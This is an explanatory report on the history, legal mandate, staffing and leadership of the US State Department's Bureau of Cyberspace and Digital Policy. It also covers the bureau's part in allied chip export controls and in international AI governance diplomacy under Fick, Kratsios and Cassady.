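# Leadership of the US State Department's Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy

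## How the bureau was created and what Nathaniel Fick built

The US State Department's Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy handles diplomacy about the internet, telecommunications, cybersecurity and digital technology. It opened on 4 April 2022. Its head is an ambassador-at-large, a Senate-confirmed diplomat responsible for a subject rather than a country. Two people have held the post. Nathaniel Fick, a former Marine officer and technology executive, served from September 2022 to January 2025. The Senate confirmed Adam Cassady on 7 August 2026, after a vacancy of more than a year and a half.

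The bureau is small, and other offices, some of them also in the State Department, do much of the country's technology diplomacy. This is because of how the department came to create the bureau.

### From a coordinator's office to a bureau

In February 2011 the State Department set up an Office of the Coordinator for Cyber Issues, attached to the Secretary's office, to lead its cyber diplomacy and work with other federal agencies. The coordinator was never in charge of the whole subject, because the economic bureau kept internet governance, digital trade and data privacy, and the human rights bureau kept internet freedom. Outsiders therefore had to work with several offices at once. For instance, the National Institute of Standards and Technology promoted its cybersecurity guidance abroad with both the coordinator and the economic bureau, according to *Cyber Diplomacy* (2020), a report by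 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress.

In June 2019 the department told Congress that it intended to create a Bureau of Cyberspace Security and Emerging Technologies. The plan would have combined the coordinator's office with an office from the arms control bureau, with 80 full-time staff and a projected budget of $20.8 million. The new bureau would have handled only security, leaving the digital economy and internet freedom to the offices that already covered them. A bill introduced in Congress that January would have put all three subjects in one office. Members of Congress objected to the department's plan, and it stalled.

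GAO then criticized the plan in two reports. For the 2020 report, officials at six departments that work with State on cyber issues (Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice and the Treasury) told GAO they had not known about the plan. State officials replied that this was an internal decision, and that the other agencies had not consulted State when they set up their own cyber offices. That may well be true, but it doesn't address GAO's practical concern that agencies doing similar work would duplicate or obstruct each other's efforts.

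The follow-up, GAO's *Cyber Diplomacy* (2021), was more damaging. When auditors asked for the data and evidence behind the plan, the department produced briefing slides and a memo from June 2018, and a later memo that the Secretary had approved. The slides listed four places to put the new bureau. According to the slides, separating cyber policy from digital policy, the option the department later chose, could make it harder to coordinate and to reach common positions. Neither the later memo nor the notice to Congress explained how the department would address this problem. The documents also did not support the proposed staffing and budget.

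Secretary of State Mike Pompeo approved the bureau in the last two weeks of the Trump administration, before this report came out on 28 January 2021, but the department never opened it. Officials started again under the Biden administration. This time they consulted the other agencies, in May and June 2021, and reviewed the department's gaps in staff and skills. Latesha Love-Grayer, a GAO director, later told a House subcommittee that the department had carried out both of GAO's recommendations (Love-Grayer, 2025). Her paper, *Cyber Diplomacy*, gives the fullest short history of the bureau.

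Secretary of State Antony Blinken announced in October 2021 that the department would create a new bureau and a separate special envoy for critical and emerging technology, both reporting to Deputy Secretary Wendy Sherman, according to Nextgov's *Blinken announces new cyber bureau at State* (2021). The plan therefore separated the bureau from the envoy from the start, which caused some of the confusion over roles described below.

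The bureau opened the following April without an ambassador. Jennifer Bachus, a career diplomat who had been deputy chief of mission in Prague, ran it as senior bureau official, the title for someone leading a bureau that has no confirmed head. The Hill listed acting heads for all three of the bureau's policy units.

### What the law says

The department set up the bureau by its own decision, and Congress gave it a legal basis eight months later, on 23 December 2022, in section 9502 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2023. The Cyber Diplomacy Act of 2021, which some commentary credits instead, never became law. LegiScan's *Cyber Diplomacy Act of 2021* (2021) shows that the bill passed the House on 20 April 2021 and went to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee two days later. It died there when that Congress ended on 3 January 2023. The mistake is easy to make because the bill also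 proposed a State Department cyber bureau led by an official with the rank of ambassador.

The text now sits in the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*. It tells the bureau's head to perform whatever duties the Secretary of State prescribes, and then lists twenty. Grouped by subject, they are:

- to be the department's principal cyberspace policy official and the Secretary's adviser on cyberspace and digital issues;
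- to lead the department's cyber diplomacy, including work on data privacy, data flows, internet governance and technical standards;
- to lead talks with foreign governments on cyberspace, cybersecurity, cybercrime and the digital economy;
- to represent the Secretary when federal agencies set cyber priorities, and to fit the diplomatic side of national cyber strategy to the rest of it;
- to support work on deterring malicious cyber activity, and to advise the Secretary and coordinate with foreign governments when a serious incident happens;
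- to promote open and secure communications infrastructure worldwide (the list has this twice, the second time adding an internet that governments, companies and civil society run together);
- to protect telecommunications networks from foreign threats and, with the Commerce Department, to secure radio spectrum in the American interest;
- to promote conditions for technology investment that suit the United States, to keep data moving across borders, and to oppose unreasonable foreign demands on American businesses;
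- to encourage other countries to adopt recognised international standards, and to build up their ability to handle cyber policy;
- to train American diplomats in cyber issues;
- to protect human rights online, to work with companies, academics and civil society, and to support the Global Engagement Center against foreign information operations;
- to do anything else the Secretary assigns.

Most of the verbs in the law's list are "promote", "support", "coordinate" and "engage". The head can lead diplomacy on these subjects, but the law grants no power to license, sanction or regulate, and it expressly leaves the existing authority of other federal agencies and officials unchanged. Neither artificial intelligence nor export controls appears in the list. An ambassador who works on either does so because the Secretary has assigned it or because it overlaps with a listed subject, such as technical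 standards.

By law, the head of the bureau reports to the Deputy Secretary. The Secretary may have the head report to an under secretary instead, but must consult the Senate and House foreign affairs committees and send them a report justifying the change, at least 15 days ahead. Under the law, the head "should" have shown competence in both cyber policy and international diplomacy, but this is not a requirement. The Secretary may also hire up to 25 people for cyber jobs in the bureau outside the normal civil service rules, at higher pay than the usual scale allows.

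### Units, staff and money

The bureau absorbed the cyber coordinator's office and the economic bureau's division for international communications and information policy, which became its two large policy units. GAO's *Cyber Diplomacy* (2024) counted 37 people in International Cyberspace Security, which handled talks on state behaviour and security in cyberspace, and 37 in International Information and Communications Policy, which worked on telecommunications networks, including 5G, and their supply chains. The third unit, Digital Freedom, had six. A fourth unit was responsible for strategy, communications, relations with Congress and managing the foreign aid programmes.

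Putting digital freedom, or human rights online, in the same bureau as security was a large part of the difference between the 2022 design and the 2019 plan. The new bureau did merge security and telecommunications work, but it took in much less of the rest. The human rights bureau kept its own internet freedom work, including the grants to civil society groups, and cybercrime stayed with the law enforcement bureau.

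For fiscal 2022 the department allocated the bureau $18 million and 92 positions. Love-Grayer gives about $24 million and 108 positions for both fiscal 2023 and fiscal 2024. GAO's 2024 report gives $21 million for fiscal 2023, and neither document explains the difference, though the later figure may be a revision. The bureau's funding and staffing in those two years were not much higher than the $20.8 million and 80 staff in the abandoned 2019 plan, though its remit was much wider.

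When he left office, Fick said the bureau had roughly 130 staff, compared with 108 positions in its budget. New posts cannot explain the difference, because the department's fiscal 2025 request added only two. More likely, the two figures count different things, and Fick may have included contractors, fellows and people on loan from elsewhere. No published breakdown shows whether he did.

### Fick's appointment

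Fick came to the job from outside diplomacy. His official biography, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Nathaniel C. Fick*, begins with his service as a Marine infantry and reconnaissance officer in Afghanistan and Iraq, the subject of his book *One Bullet Away*. From 2009 to 2012 he ran the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He then spent seven years as chief executive of Endgame, a cybersecurity software company, until the software firm Elastic bought it in 2019, and went on to run Elastic's security business. The Senate confirmed him on 15 September 2022, and he took the oath on 21 September.

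Fick had a strong record in cybersecurity but little experience in diplomacy, judged by the qualifications that Congress wrote into law three months later.

Fick also had no experience working on digital freedom. In autumn 2022 the interviewer in CyberScoop's *From ‘Generation Kill’ to driving digital diplomacy* told him that some people worried he would not make the subject a priority as a result. Fick largely conceded the point, answering, "I have to prove my credibility in some areas of our portfolio."

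In the same interview, Fick argued that the State Department should take the lead because technology now affects every other part of foreign policy and so cannot be treated as a specialism like arms control. He also argued that solving nearly any problem technology raises requires working with allies, which is the department's job. He was less sure about agreed rules of behaviour in cyberspace, which he thought were better at uniting allies than at deterring adversaries.

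### Officers and aid

The clearest thing Fick built was a corps of trained diplomats. In April 2023 he told the Defense Writers Group (2023), a forum for journalists, that the goal was to have an officer with basic cyber and digital training in every embassy by the end of 2024. The bureau set up a course at the Foreign Service Institute, the department's training school, and the Foreign Service created a skill code for the work that month, as Federal News Network's *State Dept cyber bureau plans to add tech experts to every embassy* reported. The department also made fluency in cyber topics a criterion for choosing ambassadors.

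A bureau official told GAO that the bureau had trained over 250 officers by March 2025. That exceeds the number of US embassies, but diplomats change posts every few years, and the total doesn't show whether every embassy had a trained officer.

The bureau's other achievement was a $50 million foreign aid fund for partners under attack. In CyberScoop's 2024 article *Deterrence in cyberspace is possible — and ‘urgent’ — amid ‘alarming’ hybrid attacks*, Fick counted the fund among the bureau's successes and said he wanted it multiplied, not raised by 10 or 20 per cent. The bureau also receives part of a separate fund under the CHIPS Act of 2022, the law that subsidises American chipmaking. That fund gives the State Department $100 million a year for five years for secure telecommunications and semiconductor supply chains.

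The United States gave Albania $25 million in cyber aid, which became the model for later assistance. Fick told the Project for Media and National Security that the bureau had brought in private companies to restore the Albanian government's online services before starting on longer-term improvements. The next recipient was Costa Rica, where the Conti ransomware gang had attacked the government in 2022, disrupting health care, tax collection and customs. In March 2023 the State Department announced $25 million to build and equip a centre there that would monitor government networks and respond to attacks. The United States sent more help in November 2024. Fick thought the aid had wider benefits, because Costa Rica had since become strict about which telecommunications suppliers it would trust and was urging its neighbours to do the same.

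Some of the bureau's programmes predate Fick. GAO's 2024 report lists eleven agreements under which the bureau worked with other agencies on cyber aid and training, ten of which started before the bureau existed. Their estimated funding totals about $101 million over several years, and two agreements with the Defense Department account for $70 million of that.

### What GAO found

GAO's 2024 assessment was mostly favourable. The department had followed all eight reform practices that auditors checked, and GAO concluded that the merger had left it better placed to pursue its cyber goals. Much of the evidence came from State officials, who said that an ambassador could meet higher-ranking officials in foreign governments and that cyber policy now carried more weight inside the department. Their account is plausible, though they had an interest in a favourable assessment.

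The same officials described roles that remained unclear. They said the department deliberately shared responsibilities for cyber issues, and that when several bureaus had a stake in an issue, they decided case by case who would do what. The bureau also needed more staff to meet its growth plans, and Fick acknowledged to GAO that it would struggle to compete with private employers for them.

For AI, the bureau's most important overlap was with the special envoy's office, known as S/TECH, which the department set up in January 2023 to lead on AI, biotechnology and quantum technology. Bureau officials told GAO that the two offices' work overlapped where AI policy met internet governance. Sources differ on whether Fick supervised S/TECH. He testified that he did, and GAO's 2024 report likewise states that the office reported to the Deputy Secretary through the ambassador-at-large. Love-Grayer's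 2025 testimony has S/TECH reporting directly to the Secretary, which would have put its AI work outside Fick's supervision and given it a shorter line to the Secretary than the bureau had. The arrangement may have changed in between, but neither GAO document mentions a change.

It is harder to say whether any of this made the United States or its allies safer. Livesay (2024) reported in *State Dept.'s Fick* that Fick proposed judging the bureau by how well prepared diplomats were to work on cyber and digital issues. Preparedness can be measured, but it reflects the diplomats' training rather than what they then achieve. In April 2025 Love-Grayer told Congress that GAO had not assessed the bureau's progress towards the goals of the department's 2024 cyber strategy, and that it was too early to tell whether the bureau's efforts were producing measurable results. Fick had left that January,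 and by July the department had begun moving units out of the bureau.

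## Who coordinates chip export controls with allies, and the bureau's part in it

Export controls require a government licence to send listed goods or technology abroad. The United States uses them to keep China from getting the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), not the cyberspace bureau, writes and administers these controls. Under Biden, another State Department bureau, the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation (ISN), conducted the department's export-control diplomacy. Fick spoke in favour of the controls and dealt with many of the same allies on other subjects, but there is little evidence that his bureau had a direct part in the controls.

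### Why the controls need allies

On 7 October 2022, BIS issued controls on AI chips and the equipment for making advanced chips. The equipment controls could constrain China because nearly every Chinese chip factory depended on American machines. The rules listed 11 types of advanced equipment that had no foreign substitute, according to *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

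Dutch and Japanese companies could have built substitutes, though. They had related skills, and had stayed out of these product lines mainly because competing with American firms would have cost billions for a small market share. With the Americans shut out of China, they would have had a large market to themselves. CSIS estimated that China would need decades to replace the American machines on its own, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. In that case, American companies would have lost revenue and faced stronger competitors, and the controls would have had almost no effect on China's military technology.

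Dutch and Japanese companies also made lithography machines, which project a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer and which American companies did not make. In 2019 they had more than 99 per cent of the world market for the main types. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines needed for the most advanced chips. The United States therefore wanted both governments to stop their companies from replacing American equipment in China, which exporters call "backfilling", and from selling China advanced lithography machines.

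Most allies base their export controls on common lists of sensitive goods agreed by groups such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, but Wassenaar was no help in coordinating the chip controls. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* explains that adding an item requires the consent of every member, including Russia, and can take up to three years. Wassenaar's founding document also rules out controls aimed at a particular country. In *Kevin Wolf's Testimony Before the House Foreign Affairs Oversight and Accountability Subcommittee*, Wolf, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under Obama, said the controls since 2022 are novel because they respond to threats from specific countries, China and Russia, whereas older controls were mostly about the goods themselves. The United States has to persuade each supplier country separately to adopt the newer kind of controls.

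### Who does what

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which goods need an export licence and rules on the applications. For the advanced equipment in the October 2022 rules, it reviews sales to Chinese-owned companies with a "presumption of denial", which is a ban in practice. It reviews sales to factories in China case by case if the owner comes from a more trusted country. Under its foreign direct product rule, BIS can also require a licence for goods made abroad with American technology. The State Department's own licensing office, the Directorate of Defense Trade Controls, handles weapons and munitions.

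BIS can also restrict particular buyers by putting them on its Entity List, which names foreign companies, institutions and people that exporters may supply only with a licence. Thea Rozman Kendler, then the assistant secretary in charge of export administration at BIS, told a House subcommittee on 17 January 2024 that Commerce runs a committee on which Commerce, Defense, Energy and State have equal votes, and that removing a name requires all four to agree (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Protecting Emerging Technologies for Peace and Stability in the Indo-Pacific*, 2024). State can therefore block a removal by itself. At the time, the list had 787 entries based in China, 303 of which the Biden administration had added.

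Members of Congress spent much of the hearing on the interagency committee's decision in November 2023 to remove the Institute of Forensic Science, part of China's Ministry of Public Security, from the list. The institute had been listed over abuses against Uyghurs. Representative Andy Barr asked whether the State Department had directed BIS to remove it. Kendler answered that State's vote counted the same as Commerce's. She and Eliot Kang, the head of ISN, defended the removal as a way to get Chinese cooperation against fentanyl. Barr thought it was a concession made in advance from a position of weakness. The case shows that the list serves diplomatic as well as technical purposes. The subcommittee's chair, Young Kim, put her questions about the decision to Kendler and Kang, although Fick was sitting beside them.

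Kang made the clearest claim that ISN coordinates chip export controls with allies. He testified that ISN had worked with BIS on developing the chip rules of October 2022 and October 2023, and had conducted "export control diplomacy" with allies, some of it confidential. Part of the job was helping governments that were poorly equipped to control exports. Some Indo-Pacific countries had no basic law on strategic trade, and many of them also lacked political will because China was their largest trading partner.

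ISN paid for some of this from the CHIPS Act's international technology fund. It was using the money to develop a "fusion cell" that would give partners open-source data on suspect Chinese buyers, and to help with semiconductor packaging in Southeast Asia. The bureau also receives money from the fund, but at this hearing only Kang connected the fund with export controls.

BIS mainly writes the rules and ISN mainly negotiates, but BIS also deals directly with other governments. Kendler said that BIS had a growing international policy team and regular contact with the agencies that administer controls in other countries. Those contacts had deepened while 39 economies coordinated their controls on Russia. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo also treated allies as Commerce's concern, saying in December 2024 that when setting rules she had to be sure China couldn't buy the same goods from Japan,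 Korea or Europe.

### From the October 2022 rules to the Dutch and Japanese measures

The Biden administration consulted allies on chip export controls before October 2022 but issued that month's rules without them. It was in a hurry because Chinese companies, expecting new controls, were buying equipment as fast as they could. It also wanted to show that it would not ask allies to bear costs that American companies were not bearing.

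In December 2022 Commerce put China's most advanced lithography company, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, on the Entity List. CSIS thought this probably helped win over the Dutch and Japanese, presumably because it made a Chinese replacement for their machines less likely. In late January 2023 the three governments reached a deal, although some officials preferred to call it an "understanding" because details remained open. They kept the terms quiet, probably to reduce the risk of Chinese retaliation. People familiar with the deal told CSIS that it covered both American concerns, backfilling and advanced lithography.

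Each ally then had to act under its own law. In June 2023 the Netherlands began to require licences for chipmaking equipment that it had not previously controlled, relying on an EU provision that lets member states restrict exports for reasons of public security. Japan used a 1949 trade law to require licences for 23 types of equipment. In October 2023 BIS tightened the American rules again, because companies such as Nvidia had kept selling China weaker chips that were nearly as good for training AI models.

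The allied measures are narrower than the American ones. As of early 2025, no ally had a real equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, and none had publicly put Chinese AI and chip companies on a restricted list as the United States had. CSIS argues that weak legal powers are only part of the reason, since most of these governments could do more than they have. Their ability to enforce controls and their willingness to act also matter. If so, diplomats have a lot of room to persuade them.

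The bureau's role in this sequence is hard to identify. CSIS credits the January 2023 deal to the Biden administration as a whole, Kang claimed a part for ISN, and Commerce had its own channels. Fick was sworn in only 16 days before the October 2022 rules came out, so he is unlikely to have shaped them, though he was in office for the negotiations that followed.

### What Fick said about his own part

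Fick's opening statement at the January 2024 hearing was about other work: trusted digital infrastructure, aid, and the technology dialogues that the United States had started with Singapore, South Korea and India. He came closest to claiming a part in export controls in his written testimony, *Statement for the Record* (Fick, 2024), which says that he and his team worked with Kang, Kendler and others on sanctions and on coordinating with international partners on critical technologies. That is a supporting role, and the testimony does not mention chips.

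He was most specific about undersea cables. He was about to visit the South Pacific for a project with Australia to connect island countries, and had recently been to a cable repair depot in Sri Lanka. He said China was following the same strategy with cables as it had with telecommunications equipment. In response, he wanted American, Japanese or French companies to make the cables, and mostly American technology companies to own and run them. This approach also competes with China over technology, but by offering countries an alternative to Chinese suppliers rather than by denying China technology, as export controls do.

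Fick described a limited role for himself on chips and investment. He called investment screening "a bit outside the remit of my current role", although he had views on it from his years at a venture capital firm. Representative Gerald Connolly asked what the State Department was doing about the world's dependence on chip factories in Taiwan. Fick replied that his part was to pass on lessons from Ukraine unofficially to Taiwanese counterparts, to strengthen deterrence while the United States and its partners built capacity elsewhere. Connolly openly doubted that advice on deterrence would protect the factories. His challenge was fair, but the bureau was never responsible for moving chip production.

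Fick made his most direct public statement on chip controls at a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing on 15 November 2023, published as *U.S. Leadership on Artificial Intelligence in an Era of Strategic Competition* (2024). Senator Benjamin Cardin asked how the United States would deal with countries that ignored voluntary AI standards. Fick said it should innovate faster than they do, build international norms that expose them, and use export controls on the most advanced semiconductors. He described the controls as a "small yard high fence approach", meaning strict limits on a small number of technologies. He endorsed the administration's policy but did not claim to have negotiated any of it.

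He also doubted how much controls could achieve. He told the senators that controlling access to software was "somewhere between very difficult and impossible". North Korea had built nuclear weapons under sanctions, he argued, and developing advanced software would be easier. He had been just as doubtful in April 2023, when he spoke to the Defense Writers Group less than three months after the deal with the Dutch and Japanese. He did not mention chip controls there, and he brought up entity lists only to explain why a new order against commercial spyware did not use one. Fixed lists are too easy to evade, he said, because a company can reincorporate under another name. The BIS list has the same weakness. Kang conceded in January 2024 that advanced chips were still turning up in Chinese companies after the controls, and attributed this partly to a time lag and existing stock.

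### The argument against "digital sovereignty"

The bureau's clearest contribution was an argument for why allies should cooperate at all. At the January hearing, Representative Andy Kim worried that countries with poor export-control systems would be a weak link, and asked Fick for his view. In response, Fick attacked the term "digital sovereignty", which he took to mean that a country can manage on its own in technology. He called it "one of the most pernicious terms in international technology diplomacy".

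He had given the Senate the fuller version in November, noting that even close European allies promote the idea. His alternative was "digital solidarity", which later became the central term of the department's 2024 strategy. Fick argued that companies want large markets with compatible rules, and that competing with China takes the combined research, universities and workers of many countries. He said allies should therefore coordinate their research spending and make their regulations compatible.

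The history of chip controls supports his premise. Even the United States, which has the strongest position in the industry, could not keep chipmaking equipment from China for long without Dutch and Japanese cooperation. But the same history gives allies a reason to want more sovereignty. In December 2024 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to foreign-made chipmaking equipment containing any American-origin chips. It defined those chips so broadly that, in CSIS's reading, effectively every chip in the world counts as American. A European government that has seen Washington claim authority over its companies' products might reasonably conclude that it depends too much on the United States. Fick did not address this objection in his answers at the two hearings.

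Fick preferred to work through large existing organisations and opposed forming an exclusive club of technologically advanced democracies, but the 2023 chip deal was a quiet bargain among three governments. Young Kim ended the January hearing by calling for more such deals, in which small groups of allies deny technology to an adversary, as they did in the Cold War.

### The H200 and Adam Cassady

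The main dispute under Trump has been over what the United States itself sells to China. In April 2025 the administration blocked exports of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. It reversed that decision in July and allowed sales of the more powerful H200 in December. Nvidia had to route the chips through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 per cent tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

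BIS handled the export licences. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. On 14 July 2026 Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China also controlled imports, and in August it let the first deliveries through to ByteDance and Tencent under case-by-case licences, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

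Sales then rose quickly. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in its third quarter. On 17 November, the company said it was no longer shipping them despite having US approval, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

That same week the government restricted an indirect route, in which Chinese companies rent time on chips in data centres outside China instead of importing them. A rule in force since 19 November requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. It also adds licence requirements for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned customers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule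 Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Fick had announced technology dialogues with three countries, including Singapore, so the rule may well create work for American diplomats.

The government departed from its usual division of labour in making this rule. BIS (2026) announced that it was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff. The announcement does not mention the State Department, though officials there may still have been part of the discussion.

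Adam Cassady, Trump's choice to succeed Fick, was asked about chip sales at his Senate hearing on 16 April 2026. It was the only question he got, according to Matishak in *Trump’s cyber ambassador nominee advances to full Senate vote*. Cassady replied that he had not had classified briefings on many of these topics and did not "have a strong point of view on that topic yet", but would develop one very quickly. Senator Jeanne Shaheen, the committee's senior Democrat, said she hoped he would and that, according to some briefings, the chips would give China's industry a start it could not get otherwise.

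This was a defensible answer for a nominee without access to the classified evidence, and a cautious one for someone whose president had already approved the sales. Cassady did say that the administration was balancing economic prosperity against national security. When the Senate confirmed him in August, *US cyber ambassador nominee Cassady confirmed in Senate* (Matishak, 2026) still quoted the April answer as his position on chips.

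## How the bureau represents the United States on AI in international forums

The bureau has played a larger part in diplomacy about AI itself than about chips. Under Biden, Fick and his staff argued for American AI policy in several groups of governments. Since 2025, White House officials have spoken for the United States at the largest AI meetings, while the bureau has been most visible at regional ones in Southeast Asia.

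### Who forms the position and who carries it

The White House sets the overall direction of AI policy. Biden did this through an executive order in October 2023, and Trump through the AI Action Plan of July 2025. The Commerce Department supplies much of the technical knowledge. It includes the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which works on AI standards, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications. The State Department then presents the US position to other governments through the bureau, an embassy or mission, or a more senior official.

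Under the Action Plan, the Commerce and State Departments share the international work and are to "vigorously advocate for international AI governance approaches that promote innovation" (quoted in CyberScoop, 2026).

Fick said he represented the country on the digital ministerial tracks of the G7, the G20 and ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, where the ministers in charge of digital policy meet regularly. The United States has no digital minister, so another official of suitable rank has to go. Sometimes several officials attend. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Readout of Secretary Raimondo’s Participation in the Fourth ASEAN Digital Ministers’ Meeting* lists Fick alongside Commerce Secretary Raimondo and the US ambassador to ASEAN.

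How far a meeting commits the United States depends on the kind of text it produces:

- A voluntary code, such as the G7's code for AI developers, lists practices for companies to adopt. Nobody can enforce it.
- A UN General Assembly resolution records what governments have agreed to recommend. It is not legally binding, though later negotiators often reuse the wording.
- A treaty, such as the Council of Europe's AI convention, binds the countries that ratify it. In the United States this usually takes two-thirds of the Senate.
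- A technical standard specifies how products should work, for instance so that systems from different companies can exchange data. Companies can ignore it unless a law or a customer requires it.

### From company promises to the G7 code

Fick explained the Biden administration's method to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in November 2023. The White House had first obtained voluntary commitments from leading American AI companies. The G7, a group of seven large democracies, then released a code of conduct for AI developers that drew heavily on those commitments. Next, the department wanted more companies around the world to make the commitments and more governments to adhere to the code. It also wanted other countries to take up parts of Biden's executive order.

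This sequence gave the United States an advantage, because other governments were working from promises that American companies had already accepted. It was also quick, because no one had to pass a law. But a voluntary code needs governments to keep promoting it, and the G7's leaders have since paid it less attention. In May 2026, the G7 process updated the framework under which companies report on their AI practices. AI executives joined a working lunch at the leaders' summit in France that June, but none of the nine declarations the leaders adopted mentioned the process (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

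Fick gave the senators three principles for this work. First, the United States should offer a positive vision of technology. He said a $15 million American commitment to using AI for the UN's development goals had drawn far more from private companies. Second, the United States should work with partners, as he also argued in his case for digital solidarity. Third, it had to lead the international discussion because it was competing with adversaries who were promoting an authoritarian view of technology.

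When Fick described his team's work, he was speaking for both the bureau and S/TECH, whose AI work overlapped. He also credited the US Agency for International Development with leading on AI in poorer countries. His testimony is therefore better evidence of the State Department's work than of the bureau's own. Two weeks before testifying, he had attended the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, but Vice President Kamala Harris was the senior American there, and he did not claim any part in the negotiations.

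### The UN resolution, the European treaty and the 2024 strategy

On 21 March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus an American-sponsored resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. In September the United States signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, which requires its parties to ensure that AI is used in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 countries and is separate from the European Union. The United States is not a member but took part in the negotiations.

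The bureau's part in both the resolution and the convention is uncertain. Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the American ambassador to the UN, presented the resolution in New York, and S/TECH, not the bureau, led the department's work on AI. Fick's staff may well have helped to win support for the resolution, since he had told the Senate that the department was seeking AI commitments at the UN, but that is not enough to credit them with writing it. There is even less evidence connecting them with the convention.

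Fick had a more visible role in the department's International Cyberspace and Digital Policy Strategy of May 2024, whose release he discussed at the Council on Foreign Relations' *San Francisco Meeting*. In the strategy, digital solidarity means building secure digital systems jointly with allies, companies and civil society, including helping countries that lack the money or skills to do this themselves. On AI, the strategy continued the approach Fick had described to the Senate. It treated the G7 code and the UN resolution as a basis for shared rules and called on partners to align their governance of AI and data in ways that protect human rights.

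Digital solidarity is easier to apply to aid than to regulation. Allies can share the cost of an undersea cable, but goodwill alone would not reconcile the American and European approaches to regulating AI. In May 2024 the European Union was completing a binding AI law, while the United States still relied mainly on voluntary commitments.

### Two views of international AI governance

Fick knew that international bodies with many members are slow, but he argued that the United States should stay in them. "When the United States pulls back, our adversaries and competitors fill the void," he told the Senate. He thought American rivals were trying to reshape international rules and would continue whether or not American diplomats took part.

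Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, presented the Trump administration's position on AI governance at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He argued that countries have different needs, so each should govern AI for itself. He said that international efforts are either symbolic or take away countries' right to decide for themselves, and that central control in the name of safety makes it more likely that governments will use AI for tyranny. He also said that policies focused on speculative risks protect established companies and keep developing countries out of the AI economy. He compared AI to nuclear power, which he said fear had held back for decades.

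His alternative was to help countries buy and run American AI. He announced new financing for developing countries and a Peace Corps programme to send them technical volunteers. Partner countries' own AI companies could also join the packages of technology that the United States exports.

Like Fick, Kratsios called complete technological self-containment unrealistic. He still used the word "sovereignty", which Fick had attacked, but he used it to mean a country owning and controlling AI systems within its borders, even if foreign companies built them.

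Fick and Kratsios disagreed about whether the United States could safely leave international AI rules to others. Fick assumed that somebody would write the rules, so a country that stayed out would have to accept its rivals' version. Kratsios thought that countries could decline such rules altogether and that American products would win on their merits.

Events since then give each of them some support. China has been building the World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in July 2026. That is roughly what Fick predicted, though China might have done the same with the United States fully engaged. But the United States still works with other countries on AI. In June it and 34 others signed a joint statement on AI at a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led group on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. Signing a statement is a smaller commitment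 than founding an organisation, so the two numbers are not quite comparable.

The UN's work is also less one-sided than Kratsios suggested when he complained of its "general atmosphere of fear". Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations before the UN's July 2026 meeting on AI, governments ranked building countries' ability to use AI first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Many governments may therefore share his interest in adoption. But the UN's scientific panel on AI found that the divide between countries comes from unequal influence over how AI develops as well as unequal access to it. Buying American systems would improve countries' access more than their influence.

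### Who speaks for the United States now

Kratsios also spoke for the United States at the UN Security Council's September 2025 meeting on AI, according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. The next day, the UN launched its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments and other groups, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. Axios (2025) reported that no American officials spoke at AI Safety Connect, an event held during that year's General Assembly to discuss what "red lines" for AI should look like. One of the event's founders, Nicolas Miailhe, wanted the US government to be more publicly supportive.

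The State Department's position was less absolute than Kratsios's. A spokesperson told NBC News that the United States supported like-minded countries working together on AI, and repeated the Action Plan's wording about advocating for the right kind of governance. This seems to mean that American diplomats should still attend these meetings and argue for lighter rules.

The United States did take part in the Global Dialogue's first session, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It was the first international AI forum to include all 193 UN member states alongside companies, academics and civil society. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in Kratsios's office, spoke for the United States and stressed adoption, economic growth and liberty. Tanner and colleagues describe this participation as "at the working level", meaning by officials rather than political leaders. A second session is due in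 New York in May 2027.

Kratsios led the delegation to the India summit, which also included Sergio Gor, the ambassador to India, and two under secretaries, Jacob Helberg from the State Department and William Kimmitt from Commerce, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The announcement does not mention the bureau. It assigns Commerce to include partner countries' AI companies in the export packages and NIST to help develop standards for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence.

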